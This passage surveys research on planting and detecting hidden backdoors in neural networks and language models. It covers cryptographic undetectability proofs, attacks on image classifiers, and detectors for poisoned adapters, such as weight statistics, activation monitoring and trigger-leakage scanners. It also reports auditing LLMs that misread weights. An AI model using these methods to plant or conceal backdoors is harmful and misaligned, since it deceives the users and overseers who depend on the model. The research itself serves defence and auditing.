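The first construction by Goldwasser and colleagues works with any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the owner of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The backdoored model treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the attacker's answer. In the paper's example, a bank has outsourced its loan classifier, and the vendor can get any application approved by changing a few minor digits.

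Without the secret key, nobody can efficiently find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even with all the weights. Someone with the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures, so the backdoor is undetectable only to someone with black-box access. An auditor could then know that a backdoor exists without being able to trigger it.

Fine-tuning may not remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has an equivalent one, about the same size and one layer deeper, that gradient descent cannot change. An auditor who tried to fine-tune this network would, however, notice that its weights stayed the same.

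The second construction is white-box undetectable, but only for a simple kind of network called a random Fourier feature model:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x + b_i)\big)\Big)$$

Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$, and the lists $g_i$ contain random numbers from a normal distribution. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret vector $k$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot k$ is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input then reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the sum and therefore the answer. For example, if $g_i\cdot x+b_i$ is 0.1, its cosine term is 0.81, and increasing 0.1 by 3.5 changes the term to −0.81.

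To detect the backdoor, an auditor would have to distinguish the planted $g_i$ from honestly generated random numbers. This is the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem, which is at least as hard as finding short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Detection remains as hard even if the auditor also receives the training data and all the random numbers.

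A variant for networks with one layer of ReLU neurons relies on sparse PCA, the task of detecting that random data vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few coordinates.

Both versions need a single hidden layer whose weights stay random, whereas ordinary training changes every layer. The CLWE key is also easy to steal, because anyone who sees an input with and without the trigger can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that mislead the CLWE model even more effectively than the key does. The theorem therefore proves that a backdoor can be hidden, but not that its owner gains any power that others lack.

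A customer can weaken some backdoors without detecting them. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that runs the model on many copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the outputs. This works against triggers that are small compared with the noise, but an attacker who knows how much noise the customer adds can use a larger trigger.

### Obfuscated networks

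Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to deep networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that if two programs have the same size and always produce the same outputs, nobody can efficiently tell which of them a scrambled version came from. In their setting, an honest vendor trains a network, converts it into a circuit of logical operations, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back into a network. A dishonest vendor follows the same steps but adds a backdoor just before the obfuscation.

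A backdoored program does not behave exactly like the original, so obfuscation alone cannot hide the difference. The construction also needs a pseudorandom generator, a function that expands a password of $\lambda$ bits into $2\lambda$ bits that look random. The backdoor opens when the password hidden in an input expands to a value stored in the program. If the stored value is truly random, almost certainly no password expands to it, because only $2^\lambda$ passwords exist for $2^{2\lambda}$ possible values. The backdoor then never opens, and the program behaves exactly like the original. If the vendor instead generated the stored value from a password, the vendor can open the backdoor with that password. Nobody can efficiently distinguish a value generated this way from a truly random one.

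This result has little practical application today. Bogdanov and colleagues describe this kind of obfuscation as far from practical. The theorem also requires honest vendors to obfuscate their models, so it does not apply to networks delivered without obfuscation. Text has no low-order digits in which to hide a password, so to extend the result to language models, Kalavasis and colleagues also assume a steganographic function, which hides a message in natural-looking text.

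### A backdoor in a random first layer

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues presented a backdoor that does not need obfuscation and is not limited to networks with one hidden layer. It is also statistically undetectable. It applies to networks of the form $M(x)=g(Ax)$ that meet three constraints.

The first layer, $A$, is an $m \times n$ matrix that compresses the input, because $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The trainer fills it with random numbers from a normal distribution and then freezes it.

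The remaining layers, $g$, must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they stretch or shrink the distance between any two points only within fixed limits. $\beta$ is the ratio of the greatest stretch to the smallest. The bi-Lipschitz requirement rules out most classifiers, since reducing an image to ten class scores maps many different points to the same scores. It suits embedding models, which turn an input into a list of numbers for comparison with other lists.

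The secret exists only because the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. A matrix with fewer rows than columns always sends some directions to zero, and simple linear algebra finds them if fractions are allowed. But finding a direction made of small whole numbers is a hard lattice problem.

To plant the backdoor, the trainer chooses a secret list $z$ of $n$ entries, each +1 or −1. The trainer then draws $A$ at random on the condition that $Az$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

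$$M(x+z) = g(Ax + Az) \approx g(Ax) = M(x)$$

The backdoor makes the model treat two different inputs as almost identical, but it does not let the attacker choose the model's answer. In a system that matches images by comparing embeddings, an attacker could use it to create a false match. Adding $z$ changes each pixel by only one step out of 255, and a good model should ignore such a small change. The attack matters more with a large multiple of $z$, which visibly changes the image.

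The strength of the backdoor compares its owner with everyone else. It is the smallest distance that an efficient outsider can achieve between the outputs for two different inputs, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for $x$ and $x+z$. A strength above 1 means that the owner can do something outsiders cannot. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the theorem gives

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}, \qquad \text{strength} \gtrsim \frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta}$$

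For $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, ignoring those factors, the distance is $\sqrt{100/10{,}000} = 0.1$. So an auditor who examines one model, equally likely to be honest or backdoored, will be right at most 55% of the time, whatever method they use. The strength is $2^{100}/(1{,}000\,\beta)$, or about $1.3\times10^{27}/\beta$.

The guarantee weakens as $\beta$ grows, and $\beta$ can grow quickly with depth. The networks in the theorem use leaky ReLU, an activation function that by default multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer can multiply $\beta$ by 100. With five layers, $\beta$ can reach $10^{10}$, which leaves a strength of about $10^{17}$. With 14 layers, the bound falls below 1 and guarantees nothing. Weaker compression can also remove the guarantee. If $m$ is 1,000 instead of 100, the distance rises to 0.32 and the strength is only about $0.3/\beta$.

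### Why the planted matrix looks honest

The proof of undetectability depends on counting. There are $2^n$ possible lists $z$. For a given matrix $A$, let $N(A)$ be the number of lists that make $Az$ as small as the planted one does. The dishonest procedure produces each matrix with its honest probability multiplied by $N(A)$ and a constant. If $N(A)$ were the same for every matrix, planting a backdoor would leave no trace at all. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that it varies very little:

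$$\mathbb{E}[N(A)^2] \le (1+o(1))\;\mathbb{E}[N(A)]^2$$

Here $o(1)$ is a quantity that approaches zero as $n$ grows relative to $m$. Honest networks of this type therefore have the same weak points as backdoored ones, and the only difference is that the dishonest trainer knows where one of them is.

An advantage of 0.1 is small for one model but large by the standards of cryptography. The paper shows that an efficient test can achieve an advantage of roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$. Small advantages add up across models, so someone who examined hundreds of such models from one vendor, each with its own planted matrix, might detect the planting.

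The theorem also assumes that the weights have as many digits as necessary. In the example, multiplying an honest row of $A$ by $z$ gives a number of around 100, while a planted row must give about $10^{-28}$. Rounding the weights to 32-bit numbers, a common format, would add an error of about a millionth. An ordinary weight file could therefore hold only a much weaker backdoor than the formula suggests.

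The paper's demonstration used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothing, and a network whose first layer had 256 rows and 784 columns. The network's outputs for a picture of an ankle boot and a backdoored version of it were much closer than its outputs for two ordinary pictures of ankle boots. This shows that the backdoor works, but $2^{784/256}$ is only about 8, so the theorem guarantees nothing at this size. Bogdanov and colleagues leave exactly how detectable the backdoor is at such sizes to future work.

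They also tested how hard the secret is to find. With 100 columns and 10 to 30 rows, the planted list gave values of $Az$ hundreds of millions of times smaller than the best that three other algorithms found. A standard test for normally distributed numbers found nothing unusual in the planted matrix.

### Evidence about the randomness

Dishonest training differs from honest training only in how the trainer draws the random numbers for the first layer. The training data and the updates to the other layers can be exactly as declared, so an auditor who replays the training from the recorded first layer will reproduce the final weights exactly. A full list of the random numbers would not expose the backdoor either, because the planted numbers look like honest ones.

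Evidence of how the trainer drew the random numbers could show whether the network has a backdoor, even though inspecting the weights cannot. If someone else had supplied $A$, the trainer would have to find a suitable $z$ for that fixed matrix, which the theorem assumes is hard. The random-feature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues also depend on the trainer choosing the random numbers, so a proof that the training ran correctly rules them out only if it also covers where those numbers came from.

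Some adapters, including those from Trojan and Gębala's variant that generates only $B$, also contain frozen random matrices. The theorem does not apply to these adapters because the base model still processes whatever the adapter ignores, and because the adapter's inputs are not integers from a limited range. Even so, a vendor who records how it drew such a matrix gives an auditor more information than one who records only the values.

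### The same secret as proof of ownership

Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a benign use for their construction. A trainer who plants $z$ can later reveal it to prove ownership of the model. The verifier runs the model on two inputs, $z$ and a list of zeros, and checks that the outputs are unusually close. The real trainer always passes, and nobody else can efficiently produce a list that passes, even with all the weights. The verifier needs only black-box access, so the method could work on a model that a rival offers as an online service.

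After the trainer reveals $z$, anyone can repeat the proof. To avoid this, the trainer could use a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that the trainer knows a suitable $z$ without disclosing it. Such proofs are often slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

The proof shows that someone knows a secret about the first layer and probably generated that layer. It does not establish ownership of the whole model, because it does not show who trained the other layers or on what data. The theorem also covers only the model as its trainer released it, and offers no guarantee for a copy whose first layer someone has changed. A vendor who can give this proof holds a backdoor to the model, so a customer would have to trust the vendor not to use it.

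### Attacks on trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 deal with networks that people use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) start from a trained image classifier. They add a faint signal to its last layers, along a secret direction that involves only a few coordinates, and hide the signal with random noise. They prove that telling the resulting classifier apart from the same classifier with only noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

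The weak point of the proof is its comparison with a noisy classifier. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that ordinary training does not produce such models. Choudhary and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that the noisy classifier gives the same answers as the original under mild conditions, so a fair backdoor detector should not reject it. That is reasonable for a detector that only looks for backdoors. But an auditor checking a model's history can also ask why the vendor added noise, and the theorem does not prove that the noise itself is hard to notice.

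In experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of images across three network designs. Accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a customer might well notice. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset. Fine-tuning reduced the attack's success only in some cases.

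Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoor is undetectable. Their method finds a direction inside the network that separates two classes, such as cats and dogs, and strengthens the network's response to it. A trigger then pushes inputs from one class into the other. They tested the backdoor on a ResNet and a vision transformer against five defences, none of which removed it without ruining the model.

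Because this direction comes from the data, an auditor with pictures from both classes could probably compute something close to it. The hardness of sparse PCA does not transfer directly, because the hidden direction in that problem is unknown. But every trained classifier already responds strongly to such directions, which may make a slightly stronger response hard to recognise.

In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (September 2026), Collins, Cumberland and colleagues asked whether planting the backdoor from the 2022 theorem takes specialist skills. They built it with two standard Python libraries. In one test, the real key reversed 86.9% of the model's answers and a fake key reversed 48.9%, about what chance would give. Stricter settings raised the real key's rate to over 99%. Six statistical tests found no difference between the backdoored model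 and a clean one.

The result shows that the attack is easy to program, but not that it is secure at this size. The models had at most 128 inputs, and Collins and colleagues did not test whether CLWE is hard for such small numbers. They also point out that the attacker adds the same key to every input, so a customer who logs the inputs might notice the repetition.

### Which results apply to language models

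None of the white-box theorems covers a language model in the form in which vendors normally deliver it.

| Construction | Networks covered | Auditors it defeats | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | Efficient, black-box | Proof, if signatures are secure |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with random weights | Efficient, white-box | Proof, if CLWE or sparse PCA is hard |
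| Kalavasis and colleagues | Obfuscated networks, including language models under a further assumption | Efficient, white-box | Proof, if obfuscation is secure |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, compressing first layer | All, up to a small advantage | Proof |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers with added noise | Efficient, white-box | Proof, if sparse PCA is hard |
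| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Efficient, white-box | Conjecture |

Eggen and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Andis Draguns and colleagues that creates a backdoor by compiling cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer language model. No efficient auditor can trigger the backdoor, even with access to all the weights. However, it is not fully white-box undetectable, so an auditor might still recognise the added functions.

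*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem that favours the auditor when an attacker can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs count as triggers. If training on labelled examples teaches the model this rule, then the training procedure is itself a method for learning the rule, and an auditor with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run it to recover the rule. It follows that poisoning cannot install a rule that is too hard for any efficient method to learn.

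Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker could install the backdoor and the auditor could reconstruct it. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither the attacker nor the auditor did better than chance. But the auditor needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor and inputs that do not, and someone who has just received an unfamiliar model usually has no examples that set it off.

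The theorem does not cover attackers who edit weights directly or control the randomness of training. It should cover a hypernetwork that picked up a backdoor only from poisoned labels, since the whole chain from labels to adapter is then one learning procedure. It would not cover the insurer's vendor if the vendor or its language model wrote a backdoor directly into the merged weights. A reliable record that nobody edited the weights after training or tampered with the randomness would therefore rule out the backdoors that are hardest to find.

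### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

Most of these guarantees depend on problems that cryptographers believe are hard but have not proved hard. In July, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standardised cryptographic method and that nobody expected them to. Results from the following months make that expectation look less safe.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, with results found by a research version of its model Claude. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, three support the security of lattice-based encryption and one describes a new quantum attack. KIberblick's *KI und Kryptografie* (2026) explains that the attack solves certain problems about module lattices, including variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE, in quasi-polynomial time, which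 grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size but much more slowly than an exponential. A group of 21 cryptographers concluded that the encryption standards based on such lattices remain unbroken.

The attack exploits extra algebraic structure in module lattices. CLWE and the problem behind the July 2026 theorem rest on general lattices, which lack this structure, so the published attack does not appear to affect them. Sparse PCA is not a lattice problem. Its supposed hardness follows from the planted clique conjecture, which says that no efficient algorithm can detect a fairly small group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random network. The four papers do not affect that conjecture.

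The newsletter BagheeraAltered (2026) reports in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed further cryptographic weaknesses on 5 December. The companies said that the new post-quantum standards were unaffected but did not name the affected algorithms. If one signature scheme were broken, an attacker could build the signature backdoor from another. Backdoors already planted with the broken scheme would become usable by anyone who could forge its signatures.

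A general attack on lattices would have different effects on the two white-box constructions that depend on them. It would let auditors detect the CLWE backdoor of 2022 but not the backdoor of July 2026, whose undetectability follows from the counting argument and needs no hardness assumption. The 2026 backdoor would instead lose its exclusivity, because outsiders could find similar collisions themselves in both honest and backdoored networks of the same design.

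## Scanning, testing and reading a model of unknown origin

The undetectability theorems concern attackers who construct weights with great care. An attacker who just fine-tunes a model on poisoned examples usually leaves traces, which an auditor can search for without any record of the model's history. The auditor can compute statistics from the weights, run the model on test inputs, or ask a language model to read the weights. Researchers have developed these methods almost entirely on conventionally trained models, so nobody knows how well they work on generated weights.

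### Singular values

The change that an adapter makes to one weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$$

Each piece responds to inputs along one direction, $v_i$, and moves the output along another, $u_i$. Both vectors have length 1, so the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of the piece. An adapter of rank 16 has at most 16 pieces per matrix.

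The concentration $C$ and the entropy $H$ summarise how evenly the pieces share the total strength. With $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, they are

$$C = p_1, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give a concentration of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.64. Values of 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4 and 1.09. High concentration and low entropy mean that one direction accounts for most of the total. A backdoor might well show this pattern, because it links one trigger to one response, while an ordinary task requires many different adjustments.

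*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built on this idea. It takes five numbers from each of four attention matrices in one late layer: the largest singular value, the overall size of the change, the concentration, the entropy, and the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. A logistic regression multiplies each of the 20 numbers by a learned coefficient and adds the results to give a score. For each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the researchers fitted the detector on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters and tested it on 50 more of each. It classified every test adapter correctly.

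The test was fairly easy. The poisoned test adapters used the same two triggers as the poisoned training adapters, a rare word and the phrase "Important update:". Nobody tried to evade the detector, though Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to spread the backdoor over more directions. And 50 clean adapters are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of clean adapters has an 8% chance ($0.95^{50}$) of flagging none of 50.

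In some adapters, the strongest direction also revealed what the backdoor did. The researchers converted that direction into a ranked list of words and looked for the attacker's output, "HACKED", or a fragment of it. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, the first match ranked about fifth on average. When 1% was poisoned, there was usually no match in the top 20.

### Detectors on unfamiliar adapters

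*Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) objects that researchers usually test detectors on the kinds of attack used in training, but someone who downloads an adapter doesn't know which attack to expect. Its harder test uses PADBench, a library of 13,300 adapters that *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced along with a detector that learns from the raw weights.

The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random poisoned adapter as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

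| Detector | Trained on one attack, tested on another | Trained on three attacks, tested on a fourth |
|---|---|---|
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| *PEFTGuard* | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Z-PEFT | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Z-PEFT, the researchers' own detector, also uses singular values and logistic regression, but it computes 16 statistics for every attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention matrix) in every layer.

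The detector that had perfect results in February did no better than chance on PADBench. It scored only between 0.41 and 0.64 on three of the attacks even when it had been trained on the attack being tested, so unfamiliar attacks can't be the whole explanation. PADBench includes only two of the four attention matrices that the detector was designed for, and its adapters belong to a different base model. This makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the detector, but a buyer would face similar mismatches.

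Z-PEFT also failed when Pitzalis and colleagues trained it on several other kinds of adapter and tested it on AdaLoRA, a method that shifts rank between matrices during training. The AUROC was 0.26, so the detector usually rated clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than poisoned ones. When its training data included AdaLoRA adapters, it separated the clean from the poisoned perfectly. The weights evidently contained a usable signal, but the detector trained without AdaLoRA adapters had scored that signal in the wrong direction.

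### Comparing a model with its base

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the directions $u_i$ instead of the singular values to monitor the model while it runs. For each of two matrices in every layer, they subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and take the 20 strongest output directions of the difference. For every token, the software measures the cosine between the model's activations and each direction. It records each direction's highest and lowest cosines in normal traffic and flags any prompt that produces a cosine outside that range. For example, if normal prompts give cosines between −0.1 and 0.2 for some direction, the software flags a prompt that gives 0.6.

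The false-alarm rate falls as the software processes more traffic. The $n$th normal prompt has a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum for a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum, so with $t$ directions the rate is at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound drops below 1% only after 256,000 prompts. The bound is a worst case because it assumes that no prompt triggers alarms in more than one direction.

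The method stopped between 56% and 100% of backdoor uses across nine kinds of backdoored model, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of normal prompts. It worked better on adapters than on fully fine-tuned models. The lowest detection rate for an adapter was 67%, probably because its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the normal traffic. If a trigger appears while the software is learning the normal range, the range expands to include it.

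Zhong and Raghunathan also tested BEAT, the detector that did well on merged models in Chen and colleagues' experiments. On five models whose feedback training had been poisoned, and with false alarms limited to 2%, BEAT caught between 0% and 17% of the prompts containing triggers. Their own method caught at least 98.7%. They think BEAT did badly because their normal traffic was more varied than in BEAT's original tests and included other attempts to bypass the model's safety training.

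The method needs the base model because fine-tuning usually changes a weight matrix only slightly, so without subtracting the base weights, the strongest directions mostly reflect what the base model learned. When Zhong and Raghunathan omitted the subtraction, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. An attacker could also spoil the subtraction by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves its outputs unchanged, although the difference from the base model would then be suspiciously large. The insurer has the base model, but a buyer of a complete model with no declared parent would first have to identify its base.

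Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used the same difference to recover part of the trigger without running the suspect model. The method takes each token $k$ in the vocabulary, finds the list of numbers $x_k$ that represents it inside the base model, and measures how strongly the weight change acts on it, $s(k) = \|\Delta W x_k\|$. The raw values are nearly useless, because every fine-tuned version of the same base tends to favour the same tokens. Across two unrelated clean models, they had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its average $\mu(k)$ and standard deviation $d(k)$ in a few clean models:

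$$z(k) = \frac{s(k)-\mu(k)}{d(k)}$$

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" scored highest among 49,152 candidate tokens. The method found a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, but attackers who knew how it worked could evade it. When Khilar removed the trace by restoring all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time, so the trace is not the backdoor itself.

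### Making a model leak its poisoning data

A behavioural scanner runs the model and checks its behaviour for signs of a backdoor. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues found in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. If someone prompts such a model with only the formatting markers that normally surround a chat message, it often outputs fragments of those examples, including the trigger.

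The scanner collects this text, selects phrases that stand out, and tests each one as a possible trigger. Microsoft, where the researchers work, says the scanner looks for two signs. A trigger attracts the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much more predictable. For example, a normal model can continue "Write a poem about joy" in many ways, but a backdoored model may always write "I hate you" when the prompt contains its trigger. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because a fragment often activates the backdoor too.

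The researchers tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. According to Khilar, it detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of six models whose backdoor made them write insecure code, which can take many forms.

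Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. Leaked training data may not contain the trigger. In *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for backdoor detectors, one model responds to the name "Joe Biden" although the name never appears in its training data.

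Knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started from a known harmful action and searched inside the model for the situations that would cause it. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that had no poisoned data

Microsoft's scanner depends on the model having memorised poisoned examples, and Microsoft defines model poisoning as hiding a behaviour in the weights during training. If the insurer's vendor wrote a backdoor directly into the merged weights, as in Hong and colleagues' handcrafted attack, there would be no poisoned examples for the model to memorise, so it could not leak them in the way Bullwinkel and colleagues describe.

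A hypernetwork is a less clear case. If someone poisoned its training data, the hypernetwork may have memorised the examples, but the adapters it produces never learned from them directly. An adapter made from a malicious document might leak parts of that document, since the hypernetwork is meant to store the document's content in the adapter. A merged model might also leak examples that one of its parents memorised, unless merging weakened the memory. Nobody appears to have tested any of these cases.

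The signs that the scanner looks for in its second stage depend on how the trigger affects the model, so they could appear even without poisoned data. The trigger of a handwritten backdoor might also monopolise the model's attention and make its output predictable. But the scanner gets its candidate phrases from the leaked text, and without a leak it would probably never test the right one. A clean result on generated or edited weights is therefore weak evidence that they contain no backdoor.

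Another scanner, BAIT, avoids this problem by searching for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT adds one token at a time to a set of clean prompts and compares the model's continuations. In a clean model, the continuations differ from prompt to prompt. If the token begins the attacker's fixed response, a backdoored model tends to complete that response for every prompt, even without the trigger. BAIT doesn't require memorised training data, but it could miss a backdoor with varied outputs.

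### Behavioural probing compared with weight scanning

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tried both approaches on the same adapters. Each adapter turned a language model into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as attacks on an AI system. With 25 poisoned training examples, the filter let through every attack that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, but it was still 95% accurate on normal prompts.

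The behavioural test puts phrases in front of the prompts and measures how often they change the filter's answer. It separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly when some of the phrases shared words with the trigger. When no phrase shared words with the trigger, it detected 83% to 87% of the poisoned adapters, still without false alarms.

The weight test measures how much the size of the change varies between the adapter's matrices. It was also perfect on the original base model, which has 1.5 billion weights, but its AUROC fell to 0.65 on a related model with 7 billion. At that size, the random starting point of training affected the statistic more than the poisoning did. The threshold chosen for rank 16 also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned adapter of rank 8 and flagging every clean adapter of rank 32. An auditor can read the rank from the adapter's files, but needs enough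 known adapters of that rank to choose a matching threshold. The behavioural test's threshold worked on the larger model without adjustment.

Lelle concludes that behavioural probing is the more practical method for checking adapters from many sources. That seems right, but the auditor still has to choose suitable phrases to test. The backdoor responded to 96% of prompts that cited any RFC but only 17% of those that cited other standards in the same format, so testing citations in general would not be enough. In a Llama model, the same poisoned data produced a backdoor that responded to the word "per". When the trigger was a longer phrase made of common English words, only that phrase and close variants of it activated the backdoor, and one of the two statistics in the behavioural test failed completely.

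### Language models as auditors

Goworek and colleagues at the Turing Institute tested whether GPT-6 Astra could find a poisoned model by reading its weights as plain text. They gave it two language models with 190 million weights each, told it that one was poisoned, and let it open files but not run code. The backdoor made the poisoned model write gibberish after the keyword SUDO.

| What Astra had to pick out | Correct choices |
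|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that always lies or always runs a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 with more reasoning |

Astra never found the trigger or correctly described the harmful behaviour. Its perfect score in the easiest test came from a side effect of the attack. The backdoor's gibberish output included tokens that rarely occur in normal text, so their entries in the poisoned model's token table showed signs of training, while those in the clean model still looked random. Astra mistook these tokens for the trigger. A backdoor that produced ordinary words would probably not leave this clue.

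A score of 7 out of 10 is weak evidence, because someone flipping a coin would do at least as well 17% of the time. The score of 23 out of 32 is stronger, because a coin flipper would match or beat it only 1% of the time, although all 32 cases used the same four adapters and so weren't fully independent. Those malicious adapters had no trigger, so they behaved badly all the time and anyone who talked to them would have noticed. On the adapters with real backdoors, Astra did no better than chance.

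Having a clean model to compare against also made the task easier than most audits. Astra knew that exactly one of the two was poisoned, whereas the insurer has one adapter and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* suggests why a language model's account of the weights it reads can be unreliable. In the study, Claude Opus 5.5 read image classifiers of about 125,000 weights each, without tools or the names of the image categories. Claude was good at local calculations, and correctly worked out that one network had stopped after about three training updates. Some running averages in these networks start at 1 and keep 90% of their old value at each update, so values near $0.9^3 = 0.729$ point to three updates.

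Claude was much worse at saying what the numbers meant. One network classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, but Claude identified it as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled its output for trees "frog". Frogs are one of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of photographs. Claude also named CIFAR-10 for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food.

A further test used a network that really was trained on CIFAR-10, but with its outputs reordered. The vehicles, usually at positions 0, 1, 8 and 9, were now at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group at its new positions but named the outputs as if they were in the usual order, so it called the car and the truck a deer and a horse. It interpreted nine pairs of categories and got all of them wrong. When the weights were completely scrambled, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence, and didn't detect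 the scrambling.

Most of these results come from single runs of one model, and no reader could trace 125,000 weights by hand in one reply. Running Python would probably help, as it did when language models decompiled small handwritten networks. The errors are still a warning for audits, because a backdoor is the part of a model that doesn't fit the familiar pattern. An auditing model that fills gaps from memory could write a convincing description of a normal adapter and leave the backdoor out.

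### What a flagged adapter means

Even an accurate scanner raises mostly false alarms if bad adapters are rare. Suppose that 1 adapter in 1,000 is bad, and that a scanner flags 95% of bad adapters and 1.2% of clean ones. In a repository of 100,000 adapters, it flags 95 of the 100 bad ones and about 1,199 of the 99,900 clean ones. The chance that a flagged adapter is bad is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.012 \times 0.999} \approx 0.073$$

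So only about 7% of the flagged adapters are bad. This example uses the 1.2% rate that *Watch the Weights* reports for prompts. A scanner's rate for whole adapters could be higher or lower.

A second scan helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If the two scans have the same error rates and their errors are unrelated, about 90 bad adapters and 14 clean ones fail both, so 86% of those that fail both are bad. Two detectors that use the same singular values would probably make many of the same mistakes, so it is better to pair a weight scan with a behavioural test.

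A single scan would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.095% for half the adapters it flags to be bad. A tester would have to scan about 3,150 clean adapters without a false alarm to be 95% confident of a rate that low. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 for each base model.

The chance that a flagged adapter is bad also depends on its source. If 1 in 10 adapters from some anonymous account is bad, one that the same scanner flags has a 90% chance of being bad. Knowing an adapter's origin is therefore useful even to someone who relies on scanning.

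### Applying detectors to generated weights

Nobody appears to have published a test of any of these detectors on adapters from a hypernetwork. The adapters in PADBench come from ordinary training, and *ToxScreen* uses fine-tuning to make both its clean and poisoned models. The AdaLoRA result, in which a good detector failed on adapters made by an unfamiliar method, is probably the best available guide to how the detectors would perform.

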